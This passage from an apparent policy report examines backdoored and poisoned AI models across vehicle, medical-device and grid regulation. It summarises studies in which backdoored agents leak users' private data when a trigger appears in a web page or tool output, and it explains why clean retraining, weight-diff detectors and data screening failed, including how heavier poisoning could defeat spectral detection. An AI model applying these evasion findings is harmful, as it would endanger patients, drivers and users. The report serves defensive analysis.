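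Tamang does not explain why the spectral method failed, but the formula suggests a reason. In the example above, if half the images are poisoned, the average moves to 2.5. Clean and poisoned images are then equally far from it, and both score 6.25. An attacker who knew the defender's methods might therefore deliberately poison more images. Counting the images in the target category could reveal this, since the category has doubled in size, but only if the developer knew how large it should be.

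False alarms also differed between the datasets. With no poisoning, clustering flagged no X-rays in any of the five runs. On CIFAR-10, it flagged nothing in three runs, but 1,731 and 1,499 clean pictures in the other two, or about 3%. At that rate, a developer checking a million scans for 250 poisoned ones would have to review about 30,000 false alarms.

The medical result is encouraging, but the test was easy because the images were only 28 pixels wide, the trigger was a solid square, and at least 1% of the data was poisoned. Tamang did not test attacks designed to evade these methods. The defender also needs the full training set, which hospitals rarely have, and neither do manufacturers that start from someone else's pretrained weights.

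### Whether clean retraining removes a backdoor

A manufacturer without the original training data can still train a model further on its own clean examples. In earlier experiments, this nearly eliminated one backdoor in a driving-advice model but only weakened those in lane detectors.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested whether training on clean data removes backdoors from AI agents, which are language models that use websites and software tools. When a trigger appeared in a web page or a tool's output, the agent sent the user's private information to the attacker. The team trained the backdoored models on up to 5,000 clean examples of tool use, or on a clean version of the web-browsing data that had planted the backdoor. The attack success rate stayed above 90% for the tool-using agents and at 100% for the web agents.

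Reinforcement learning did not remove the backdoor either. Three rounds of training on clean tasks raised one agent's success rate on its normal work from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the attack's success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The likely reason is that the trigger never appeared during this training, so the agent never lost reward for responding to it.

These results may not carry over directly to cameras or X-ray programs. The backdoors in the clean-data test were also unusually strong, because 25% or 50% of the data used to plant them was poisoned. But a manufacturer has no good way to tell whether retraining has worked, because measuring the attack success rate requires knowing the trigger.

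Boisvert and colleagues also tried Watch the Weights, a detector that compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, then looks for tasks that make unusual use of the changes. It flagged every attack, but also 97% of harmless tool tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks, which made it useless in practice. The researchers attribute the false alarms to the examples of normal activity they used to train the detector, which differed too much from the real tasks.

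Screening the training data with other AI models worked little better. On poisoned web data, the most sensitive of four screening models flagged 7.5% of the malicious examples and 9.3% of the harmless ones. In a test where the malicious examples contained the attacker's written instructions, one screening model caught 69.3% of them with no false alarms, but enough remained to plant a backdoor.

### Tampering outside the weights

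A model with good weights can still misbehave if other parts of the system have been changed. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) altered the outputs of language models by changing only configuration files and the code that handles the model's answers. In *DiffusionHijack*, You, Zheng and colleagues (2026) controlled an image generator's output by tampering with its source of random numbers, while the model file stayed identical to the official release.

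*One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) explains that an attacker who controls the random numbers used in training can influence what a model learns, and offers a tool that replaces insecure random-number functions as a program runs. Attackers can also target the runtime, as the malicious add-on for ONNX Runtime showed. Inspecting a finished model's weights will not reveal a changed runtime or configuration file. A manufacturer can make such changes easier to detect by signing the whole package and having the device verify all of it at startup.

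### Limiting the harm from an undiscovered backdoor

Some safeguards, such as independent monitors, work even if nobody knows that a backdoor exists. The dose limit in the GlucOS insulin system is one such monitor. These monitors work best when a short program can calculate a safe output.

Staged updates limit how many devices receive a bad file at once. If a supplier with 200,000 vehicle chargers updates 1% of them and waits a week, a fault that shows up immediately will disable 2,000 chargers instead of all of them. An hour's pause after the first small group could have prevented most of the damage from CrowdStrike's faulty file. Staging would not stop a backdoor set to activate on a date after the rollout. The supplier can learn more during the wait by running the old and new models on the same inputs and investigating where their answers differ.

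Rollback means returning to an earlier version. It has to work even when the main software won't start, and the earlier version has to be clean. If the labelling firm in the X-ray example poisoned data that the company has used for three versions, going back one version won't help. Attackers can also misuse rollback to reinstall software with a known vulnerability, so a device should accept only versions that the manufacturer still approves.

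Comparing models from different suppliers can protect individual patients, even when an attack affects too few scans to show up as a pattern. Suppose a hospital runs two programs on 1,000 scans a week and they disagree on 40. A radiologist reads those 40 first, without seeing either program's answer. If one program has a backdoor that hides a tumour and the other program finds 90% of tumours, the scan with the hidden tumour has a 90% chance of being among the 40. This check fails if both suppliers started from the same backdoored model, but an accurate AI-BOM could reveal that they share a starting model.

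In a moving car, there is no time for a person to settle a disagreement between two models. If the car compares their answers ten times a second and one comparison in 1,000 gives a false alarm, there will be a false alarm about every 100 seconds. Braking each time would itself be dangerous. The carmaker could require a disagreement to last half a second before the car reacts, but at 50 km/h the car would travel about 7 metres in that time.

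## What vehicle rules require and where they stop

Inventories, signatures and backdoor scans protect a car only if somebody uses them. Vehicle rules leave most of that choice to the carmaker, as one hypothetical delivery illustrates:

1. A stranger posts a driving model on a public site. It contains a backdoor that makes it lose sight of delivery riders in yellow, like the one in the BadDreamer experiment.
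2. A small software firm downloads the model, fine-tunes it on its own footage and sells the result. The backdoor survives.
3. A second company builds the model into perception software, and a third puts that software into a camera unit.
4. A carmaker fits the camera to a new car.

The small firm is a third-tier supplier, meaning there are two other companies between it and the carmaker. Nobody in the chain knows about the backdoor, and the car passes its ordinary tests.

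### UN Regulation 155 and the carmaker's risk assessment

In Europe, Japan and many other places, a government authority has to approve each type of vehicle before the carmaker can sell it. This is called type approval. A technical service, usually a testing company that the authority appoints, does much of the checking. The EU's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act largely leave cars to this system.

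UN Regulation 155 covers cybersecurity. According to Deloitte, new vehicle types had to comply from July 2022 and all newly produced vehicles from July 2024. The current text, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), sets out two stages. The carmaker first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its cybersecurity management system, which covers how it finds and treats risks from development until the last car is off the road. It must show how that system will manage "dependencies that may exist with contracted suppliers".

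The manufacturer then applies for approval of the particular vehicle type, for which it must "identify and manage" supplier-related risks and carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment. The authority or technical service checks the documents and tests a vehicle to confirm that it has the protections they describe.

In the test case, the carmaker would submit its risk assessment, its protections, its test results and a description of how it considered the supply chain. The regulation's list of threats includes "hardware or software, engineered to enable an attack", which fits the backdoored model well. But the only remedy listed for this threat is to follow cybersecurity best practices in development, and the regulation doesn't mention model weights or training data.

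Another listed threat is software altered before the update process begins. The listed remedy is a secure update procedure, but that procedure would still deliver the altered file to every car.

An authority could still demand to know where a model's weights came from, though it has no explicit duty to ask. If a listed remedy is not sufficient, the carmaker has to find another, and the authority must refuse approval if it has too little information to judge the vehicle's security. Carmakers and suppliers must provide enough information for proper checks, even if it includes trade secrets. But the authority's tests focus on the risks that the carmaker rated as high, so testers might never look for poisoned weights if the carmaker rated them as a low risk.

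### Contracts down the supply chain

Only carmakers can obtain approval under Regulation 155, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority. Carmakers must identify which suppliers could introduce a risk and pass security requirements down to them, usually by contract.

ISO/SAE 21434, an industry standard from 2021, describes how to divide cybersecurity work between customers and suppliers. A customer evaluates whether a supplier can develop securely and includes security requirements in its request for quotation. The two companies then sign a cybersecurity interface agreement, which sets out who does what. Each supplier repeats this with its own suppliers. A developer who uses a ready-made component has to gather enough information to judge whether it suits the purpose.

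The test case would involve three such agreements, but none with whoever posted the model. The third-tier firm would have to judge the model from its public page, and most of the Hugging Face inventories that Erfan and colleagues generated named no training datasets. The standard has no specific test for weights or poisoned data, so any requirement to check their origin would have to be written into the contracts. If each of the three agreements had a 70% chance of passing that requirement on, it would reach the third-tier firm only about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

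The carmaker may not know the firm exists. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers, warned the US road safety agency, NHTSA, that visibility into lower-tier suppliers "can be limited" and that foreign ones may be beyond a regulator's reach. The group was arguing for lighter supply-chain requirements, so it had a reason to stress these limits, but the same limits make it risky to rely on contracts alone.

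Regulation 155 does not make ISO/SAE 21434 compulsory. It mentions the standard only in a footnote, as an example of what an authority's assessors should know. In April 2026 the UN's cybersecurity task force discussed whether to add approval of individual components to its future work, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. Component approval would let an authority examine the camera unit itself, but someone would still have to ask about the model inside it.

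### Standards for malfunctions, performance limits and data

Carmakers also use three safety standards that could each expose part of the problem.

ISO 26262 is the main standard for functional safety in cars. Engineers list hazards, such as failing to brake for a cyclist, and rate each one by how severe the injury could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. The worst hazards require the strictest development methods. The standard covers malfunctioning electronics and software and leaves deliberate attacks to security engineers. Safety and security teams still have to communicate.

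One part of it could still help, because it requires engineers to look for common-cause failures. If they found that a car's main camera and its backup ran the same model, they would have good reason to separate the two even if they didn't suspect a backdoor.

ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a camera failing to make out a cyclist against low sun. Developers search for hazardous situations they don't yet know about and try to make the remaining ones acceptably rare. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, but developers could still find the backdoor by luck during this search, because riders in yellow are common in some cities. They would probably miss the one-in-a-million trigger from the earlier calculation.

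ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, comes closest to covering the test case. It applies to safety-related AI in vehicles and requires developers to specify what their datasets must contain, check the datasets and keep records of them. Developers must also justify their confidence in the software tools they use to build models. The standard addresses errors and gaps in the data, but not an attacker who plants examples designed to pass the checks.

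The third-tier firm could document its own footage under this standard but not the stranger's. An assessor would discover this gap only by insisting on records for all the data behind the model, not just the fine-tuning data. The firm's customers would have to demand those complete records, since Regulation 155 does not require them.

### Whether new weights count as an approved change

UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates, defines software as the part of an electronic control system that consists of "digital data and instruction", according to the copy in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*. A model's weights are digital data, so a new set of weights should count as a software update. This is an inference, because the definitions of software and of an update don't mention machine learning.

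The carmaker must keep a record of every software version, with a hash or similar fingerprint. It can also give the software behind an approved function an identification number. *Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156*, from UL Solutions, gives the example of a number for steering software that starts with "RX79", after the UN steering regulation, and continues with a code for the software version.

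An update does not automatically need new approval. Under *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, that depends on whether the approval documents need changing, whether the old test results still cover the vehicle, and whether a changed function affects its approval. The carmaker makes this assessment first, and also records the update's purpose, the systems it may affect and confirmation that the update passed its tests.

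If the third-tier firm switches to a different public model and sends the carmaker new weights, the hash changes and the carmaker has to record a new version. If the car does equally well in its tests, the carmaker might reasonably conclude that the existing approval still applies. When it records the update, it does not have to include who trained the model or on what data.

A hash check would not detect a backdoored model that was in the car from the start, but once somebody discovered the problem, the carmaker could use the record to identify which cars had those weights.

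### The 2026 rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its first global rules for cars that can do all the driving themselves, in two versions. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that countries can write the first, a global technical regulation, into their own law, either with type approval or by letting carmakers certify themselves. Under the second, UN Regulation 185, participating countries recognise one another's type approvals.

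UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main requirements. A carmaker needs an audited safety management system, a data recorder in the car, continuous monitoring after sale, and evidence from simulations, tracks and roads. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human. The carmaker also submits a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum that the rules depend more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests.

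Regulation 185 will probably take longer to come into effect than the month or so UN News expected. The United Nations (2026) formally notified countries of it on 30 July, and they normally have six months to object. That fits the forecast of late 2026 or early 2027 in CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026). In September, officials were still reviewing the guidance on interpreting the rules.

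The Alliance for Automotive Innovation noted in its comments that the draft of the global version had a section on passing safety requirements down the supply chain. If the test car were a robotaxi, an assessor reviewing its safety case could therefore reasonably ask for evidence that a downloaded model is safe. But AUTOCRYPT describes the new rules' approach to cybersecurity as consistent with Regulations 155 and 156, which never mention model weights, so much would depend on whether the assessor thought to ask.

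### Self-certification and the American supplier ban

The United States has no type approval. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate and order recalls if a defect appears later. NHTSA's cybersecurity best practices are voluntary. In the test case, no federal safety official would examine the model's documents before the car went on sale.

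Recalls can still work once somebody finds a problem. In 2015 two researchers took control of a Jeep remotely through its entertainment system, and Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. NHTSA then looked into whether the system's supplier, Harman, had sold similar units to other carmakers. The researchers had demonstrated that vulnerability in public, whereas an unnoticed backdoor would give NHTSA nothing to investigate until people were hurt, and perhaps not even then.

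The United States supported the new automated-driving rules, but that does not make them American law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to start the process of adopting some or all of the global regulation, or give notice of why it cannot. The Alliance also supported the regulation at the UN, but it opposes reviewing safety cases before sale and argues that NHTSA has no legal authority to do so.

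A separate American rule, issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), restricts suppliers by country. It took effect on 17 March 2025. The rule bans, starting with model year 2027, certain software from companies under Chinese or Russian control, so it already affects new cars. The hardware ban starts with model year 2030, or on 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year. The bureau has since allowed three types of otherwise prohibited transaction, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Import Ban on Connected Vehicles Narrowed with General Authorizations*.

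The text in eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), the government's online edition of its regulations, covers less than the word "software" suggests:

- **Function.** The software has to directly enable the car's wireless connections or a system that can do all the driving. A camera model that only assists a driver would normally fall outside the rule.
- **Weight.** The rule excludes vehicles over 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg), so it would not cover a full-size city bus like the Yutong bus that Ruter tested.
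- **Firmware.** The rule excludes software whose main purpose is to control a particular hardware device.
- **Age.** It excludes software subcomponents supplied before 17 March 2026, unless a company under the control of a foreign adversary has maintained or changed them since.
- **Open-source code.** It excludes software whose complete human-readable source code anyone may use, change and share. The exclusion ends if a company modifies the code for its own product and does not share the result.

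A public driving model may not qualify for the open-source exclusion, because nobody can read its weights as source code. Even if it did qualify, the third-tier firm's private fine-tuning would probably end the exclusion. Both points are open to argument because the definitions do not mention weights or training data.

If the test car is a robotaxi, the rule applies. At least 60 days before the first sale of each model year, the carmaker must declare that no company under Chinese or Russian control designed, developed, made or supplied the software. It must also have records identifying the author, supplier, component name and time of every proprietary addition. Regulation 155 has no provenance requirement this specific. The records would include the third-tier firm's fine-tuning but might omit the public model underneath it.

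These records are meant to establish nationality, though. If the stranger was German, the carmaker could truthfully declare that the software complied, even though the backdoor would be just as dangerous. If the stranger worked for a Chinese company but posted the model anonymously, the carmaker might never find out. The ban applies only to carmakers that act "knowingly", which includes deliberately avoiding the facts. A poisoned model could also arrive in a later software update, which does not by itself require a new declaration.

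Across all these rules, the documents in the test case would be:

| Rule or standard | Main document | Who examines it | Duty to check the origin of weights or data |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Risk assessment and supply-chain description | Authority or technical service | None stated, but the authority may ask |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Agreement between customer and supplier | The companies and their auditors | Only if the contract includes it |
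| ISO 26262 | Hazard analysis and safety evidence | Safety assessor, often in-house | None |
| ISO 21448 | Analysis of limits and test results | Safety assessor, often in-house | None |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Dataset specifications and records | Developer and safety assessor | Data quality, not tampering |
| UN Regulation 156 | Record of versions and hashes | Carmaker, then authority if approval is affected | None stated |
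| UN Regulation 185 | Safety case | Authority | Depends on the evidence it demands |
| US supplier rule | Declaration and supporting records | Commerce Department, if it chooses | Nationality of developers and suppliers |

### How approval works in practice

Regulation 155 can keep a car off the market. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 because updating the older design to meet the cybersecurity rules was not worthwhile. That case does not show that authorities look closely at AI suppliers, and there seems to be no public record of an authority refusing approval, or a carmaker recalling cars, because of where an AI model's weights came from.

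Outsiders have little chance to find out more. Approval authorities share their decisions and supporting documents with one another through a secure database, and carmakers report at least once a year on attacks and on whether their protections still work, but none of this has to be public. The Commerce Department also does not publish its decisions on individual exemptions from the supplier ban.

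EY's and Ruter's different conclusions about Yutong suggest that a document check can miss what an examination of the vehicle reveals. Regulation 155 goes further than EY did by requiring tests on an actual vehicle. But those tests confirm the protections that the carmaker has documented, so they can miss a backdoor that the carmaker doesn't know about.

### Whether authorities should approve processes

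Defenders of process-based approval argue that rules should set a safety goal and let companies decide how to reach it. CLEPA, which represents European car suppliers, praises the new automated-driving rules for applying to any technology. This flexibility helps address planted faults. Regulation 155 does not mention model weights, but the "exhaustive" risk assessment it requires can cover them without an amendment. An assessor can also ask about a supplier's history, which a driving test cannot reveal.

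The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that process rules depend on the judgement of whoever applies them and do not guarantee a minimum level of safety. It adds that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft automated-driving rules envisaged. The Alliance's members would bear the cost of those assessments, and its comments were not about backdoors. But its point about capacity is serious here, because an assessor who knows little about machine learning may accept a well-written risk assessment that leaves out pretrained models.

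The Alliance would prefer objective performance tests, but these would be less effective against a backdoor, because a carmaker could meet every measurable requirement with the backdoored camera. Performance tests are still essential for ordinary faults. In its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the international motoring federation FIA calls for continued refinement of the new rules as the technology matures.

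Authorities could usefully require carmakers to list every model and dataset behind a safety-related set of weights, with a hash for each and a clear mark wherever the history is unknown. This duty would be narrow and leave little to an assessor's judgement. The G7's recommended AI inventory already includes most of this information. In the test case, the list would show that the car's ability to detect cyclists depended on a model from a stranger. The authority could then demand an independent emergency brake, or a model with a better history, before anyone found the backdoor.

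## What medical device rules require and where they stop

Unlike the UN's vehicle rules, American law requires the makers of most new connected medical devices to give the regulator an SBOM. But an SBOM lists software, and no American or European rule now in force for medical devices expressly requires a manufacturer to show where a model's weights or training data came from.

### Section 524B and the devices it covers

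Most AI devices reach the American market through a 510(k), a submission in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the FDA agrees, it "clears" the device.

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act made cybersecurity part of this process. It has applied to 510(k)s and the other main types of submission since 29 March 2023. According to *It's the Law Now* (Won and Shapiro, 2023), the FDA planned to add the section's requirements to its "refuse to accept" checklist that October, which would let the agency turn away a submission that lacked the required documents.

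The law covers "cyber devices", which the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines as devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA's guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), interprets this broadly. Even a device whose USB port is used only for servicing counts as able to connect to the internet, because somebody could use the port to connect it. A program that reads chest X-rays on a hospital computer would almost certainly count as a cyber device.

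The manufacturer of a cyber device has three main duties:

1. It must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including a way to handle reports from outside researchers.
2. It must have processes that provide "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems, such as update servers, are secure. It must also release patches on a regular cycle, and as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities that could cause "uncontrolled risks", the FDA's term for an unacceptable remaining risk to patients.
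3. It must provide an SBOM that includes commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components.

The law refers to vulnerabilities and does not mention deliberately altered parts. But the FDA defines a vulnerability as a weakness that somebody could exploit, which includes a backdoor. The duty to release a patch should therefore apply once the manufacturer knows about the backdoor.

### What the FDA only recommends

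Most of the FDA's 60-page guidance is advice. When the FDA writes "should", it is recommending something, not requiring it. For example, the FDA recommends that manufacturers consider supply-chain risks when they work out how someone might attack a device. It also recommends that they explain how they would deal with an attack that could harm many patients at once.

The recommended tests include penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the device, and fuzz testing, in which they feed it malformed data. A backdoor in the model's weights might be triggered by a small mark in one corner of an X-ray. Such an X-ray is not malformed, so neither test is likely to reveal the backdoor.

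The FDA's quality rules make one check on suppliers compulsory. They incorporate ISO 13485, an international standard that requires manufacturers to make sure their suppliers meet the manufacturers' own requirements. But a manufacturer may not have set any requirements for a model it downloaded. The FDA also generally doesn't assess compliance with the quality rules when it reviews a 510(k) submission, so an inspector might not ask about the model until long after the device went on sale.

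The guidance mentions AI once and never mentions model weights or training data, so it is unclear whether weights belong in the SBOM. The FDA cites a NIST definition of software that includes data stored in hardware, so a careful manufacturer might list the weights as a component. The entry would identify the model but would not show that anyone had checked it for tampering. Training data normally never enters the device, so an ordinary SBOM would leave it out.

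The guidance could also make changing a device's AI model look less risky than it is. When a change to a device requires another submission, the FDA recommends less cybersecurity paperwork if the change is unlikely to affect security. One of its examples is an algorithm change that doesn't alter the software's structure or connections. New weights from a different supplier could fit that example, even if they contained a backdoor.

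### The draft guidance on AI

The FDA deals with these questions more directly in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), but this guidance is still a draft marked "Not for implementation". The final version, previously on the FDA's B-list of planned documents, is now a top priority for the fiscal year that ends in September 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

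In the draft, the FDA asks manufacturers that use a pretrained model to explain how they obtained it and which dataset its developer used. They should also describe who labelled their own data, what instructions the labellers had and how they settled disagreements. A reviewer could then at least see that an X-ray program depended on a model from an unknown source.

The draft lists data poisoning as a cybersecurity risk and mentions backdoors that attackers plant during training. Its suggested defences against poisoning include cleaning and authenticating the data, looking for anomalies and checking hashes. Hash checks would not detect poisoning by the labelling firm, and a manufacturer that downloads a model without its training data cannot search that data for anomalies.

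The FDA also says that test images should generally come from different hospitals than the training images. This is a good way to catch a model that has learned the quirks of one hospital's scanner. But it would do little to reveal a backdoor, because those images would not contain the attacker's mark either.

| Information or check | Status in the US | Does it cover weights or training data? |
|---|---|---|
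| SBOM | Required for cyber devices | Not mentioned |
| Plan for vulnerabilities | Required for cyber devices | Not mentioned |
| Control of suppliers | Required by quality rules | Depends on the manufacturer's requirements |
| Analysis of supply-chain risks | Recommended | Not mentioned |
| Origin of a pretrained model and its data | Draft recommendation | Yes |
| Defences against data poisoning | Draft recommendation | Yes |

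Finalising the draft would not make its recommendations compulsory. However, section 524B lets the FDA add cybersecurity requirements by regulation, so the agency could probably require a record of each model's origin without a new law.

### Updating a cleared model

A manufacturer normally needs to file a new submission with the FDA if it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For AI, this could mean a submission each time the manufacturer retrains the model. A predetermined change control plan avoids this by letting the FDA review planned changes in advance.

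The FDA finalised *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), its guidance on these plans, in December 2024 and issued a newer version in August 2025, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). A plan describes the planned changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their risks. A manufacturer that follows its plan can release those changes without another submission.

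Suppose the maker of the X-ray program has a plan to retrain it every six months on new scans. The maker may release each version that finds at least 95% of collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test images, a test the FDA has reviewed in advance. If somebody at the labelling firm poisons the new scans, the retrained model could still pass, because the test is not designed to detect poisoning. It could then reach every hospital without the FDA reviewing that version.

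The plan could include better checks. The manufacturer could promise to record the source of every new batch of scans, screen that batch for poisoning and release each version to a few hospitals first. It could also promise to stop all updates if it learned that a supplier had been compromised. The FDA would then be approving a process that dealt with the risk, even though it would not see each new model.

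A plan may be less useful for repairing a device if its base model is found to have a backdoor. Permission to retrain on new scans probably does not cover switching to a different base model. Retraining the original model would stay within the plan but might not remove the backdoor. The manufacturer might therefore need a new 510(k), which could take months.

### The EU's device law and the AI Act

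In the EU, a program that helps doctors diagnose patients normally needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that governments authorise to assess products. Under the Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art and manage risks, "including information security". They must also specify the IT security measures the software needs to run safely.

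A notified body could use these general duties to ask about a base model, but the regulation does not mention pretrained models, training data or SBOMs. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires SBOMs for many connected products but excludes medical devices.

The AI Act is more specific. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that a notified body must assess. Article 15 requires these systems to have measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data or on "pre-trained components used in training". The technical documentation must describe where the training data came from and how the manufacturer used any pretrained systems from other companies.

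These duties come closest to covering a poisoned base model, but they have two weaknesses. Article 15 sets no particular test, so much depends on what the notified body accepts as appropriate. And although suppliers of AI components must agree in writing to give the manufacturer the information it needs, most components released under a free and open-source licence are exempt. A manufacturer that downloads a free image model would still have to document it, perhaps without the developer's help.

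The duties also don't apply to devices yet. The EU postponed them in 2026, and the Council gave final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and August 2028 for the rest. Medical devices fall under the August date, a year later than planned. Devices on sale by then will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

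Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mainly gained time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. But the delay is a drawback for a hospital worried about backdoors, because new devices can go on sale for another year without meeting Article 15.

The Act's duties could also change before they reach devices. According to Wery's *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?* (2026), the deal behind the amendments was partly meant to remove double regulation. In December 2025, the European Commission separately proposed treating medical devices more like cars, which the Act covers mainly through their own sector's rules. If legislators adopt that proposal, Article 15 will affect devices only as far as device law incorporates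 its requirements.

### A backdoor found after clearance

Suppose a manufacturer built an X-ray program on a free public image model. The FDA cleared the program in 2025, and 200 hospitals in the United States and Europe use it. In 2027 a researcher discovers that the base model has a backdoor that makes it treat any image with a small mark in one corner as normal.

The manufacturer is responsible for noticing a backdoor in the base model its device uses. Its plan under section 524B has to cover monitoring for vulnerabilities, and the FDA recommends watching for reports from researchers, software suppliers and NIST's vulnerability database. But a backdoored model may never appear in that database, and whoever posted the model has no duty under device law to warn the manufacturer. If the SBOM doesn't name the base model, hospitals can't check for themselves.

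People may not detect the problem from the program's results either. The FDA generally does not require a 510(k) to include a plan for monitoring performance, and the program's errors could look like ordinary human mistakes in radiologists' reports.

Once the manufacturer knows about the mark, the manufacturer can add it to X-rays of collapsed lungs and see whether the model's answers change. If the mark changes none of 300 answers, the manufacturer can be about 95% confident that the backdoor works less than 1% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Testing a known mark is much easier than finding an unknown trigger. But the original attacker may have planted a second trigger, so passing this test would not prove the model safe.

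If the backdoor still works, the main duties are:

| Step | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |
| Report serious harm, or a malfunction that could cause it | Manufacturer, within 30 days, or 5 working days in urgent cases | Manufacturer, within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and serious public health threats |
| Report a safety fix or recall | Manufacturer, within 10 working days of starting it | Manufacturer, normally before starting it |
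| Carry out the recall | Manufacturer, and the FDA can order it | Manufacturer, and national authorities can order it |

American hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but they do not have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody.

Whether the first report is required could be hard to judge. If nobody has ever used the trigger, the program may have met its specifications on every scan so far, and the manufacturer might argue that it has not malfunctioned. The manufacturer would have a much weaker argument for doing nothing, because a backdoor that can hide a collapsed lung would probably count as a critical vulnerability under section 524B. The fix would normally need its own report if it was meant to reduce a risk to health.

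Under its 2016 guidance on cybersecurity after sale, the FDA does not intend to enforce that reporting requirement if nobody has been seriously harmed and the manufacturer meets three conditions. It must warn customers within 30 days, fix the problem within 60, and belong to a group that shares information about threats. This policy encourages quick repairs, but rebuilding a medical AI model on an uncompromised base model and validating it again could easily take longer than 60 days.

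A software fix can count as a recall, so the manufacturer does not always have to remove the product. In this case, it should first tell hospitals to stop relying on the program. Radiologists could go back to reading scans in the usual order, which would be slower for urgent patients but remove the backdoor from the process.

Other manufacturers may have used the same base model. The FDA could search the SBOMs it holds, but many might not list model weights, so it might have to ask each company. There seems to be no public record of a recall over a backdoored base model, and nobody knows how quickly the FDA could find all the affected devices.

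### Devices and software outside the rules

Section 524B applies when a manufacturer makes a submission. It does not cover a device that the FDA cleared before 29 March 2023 unless the manufacturer later changes the device enough to need a new submission. The FDA can still act on a known danger in an older device under general powers that the U.S. Code preserves. But a hospital may use equipment like the Contec monitor for years without receiving an SBOM. Some low-risk devices need no submission, so section 524B does not cover them, although the FDA's recommendations do.

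Some hospital software is not legally a medical device. American law excludes certain programs that give recommendations to health professionals, if the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The exclusion does not cover programs that analyse medical images, so the X-ray program is still a device. A language model that summarises treatment guidelines for doctors might qualify for the exclusion, and section 524B would then not require its developer to provide an SBOM or a plan for vulnerabilities. This kind of product could use one of the poisoned language models that gave harmful medical advice in experiments.

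Hospitals also build models for their own patients. In the EU, they can do this without a notified body's certificate if they meet certain conditions, including that no equivalent device on the market would meet their patients' needs equally well. In the United States, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to create a separate system for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He opposes both regulating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. A hospital that downloads a base model takes on the manufacturer's job of checking it, but may have fewer staff than a manufacturer who know how to do so.

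The rules for medical devices that use generative AI are still at an early stage. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should assess the risks of these devices before and after sale, and Taylor reports that draft guidance is among the agency's priorities for the coming year.

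## What electricity rules require and where they stop

Vehicle and medical device rules mostly apply to a product before it goes on sale. Electricity rules usually apply to the company that runs the equipment, and only if the equipment matters enough to the wider grid. The EU is now adding rules for the products themselves, and both the EU and the United States have started to restrict inverters based on where they come from.

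### Supply-chain plans and software checks in North America

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them and can order new ones. The standards are binding, and utilities that break them can face fines.

Two of the standards deal with altered software. CIP-013 requires a utility to have a plan for managing supply-chain risks when it buys important control systems. The plan must cover matters such as how vendors will report security incidents and how the utility will control their remote access. CIP-010 applies later and requires the utility to verify, before it installs or changes software, who supplied the software and that nobody has altered it since.

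In the text quoted by Alrich (2020), a blogger who follows these standards, CIP-013 refers to verifying all software and patches from the vendor, but CIP-010 requires the check only when the supplier offers a way to do it. If a supplier publishes no hash or signature, the utility can install the software unchecked. In July 2026, *NAESB 1b language supporting NERC CIP R1 1.6* (Brooks, 2026) proposed contract wording that would require suppliers to provide a way to verify their software. But CIP-013 doesn't hold a utility responsible for the final terms of its contracts or for whether the vendor follows them.

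Like other integrity checks, this one would miss a model poisoned before release. NERC's *Software Integrity & Authenticity*, guidance on an earlier version of CIP-010, describes the aim only as making sure software has not changed since it left its source.

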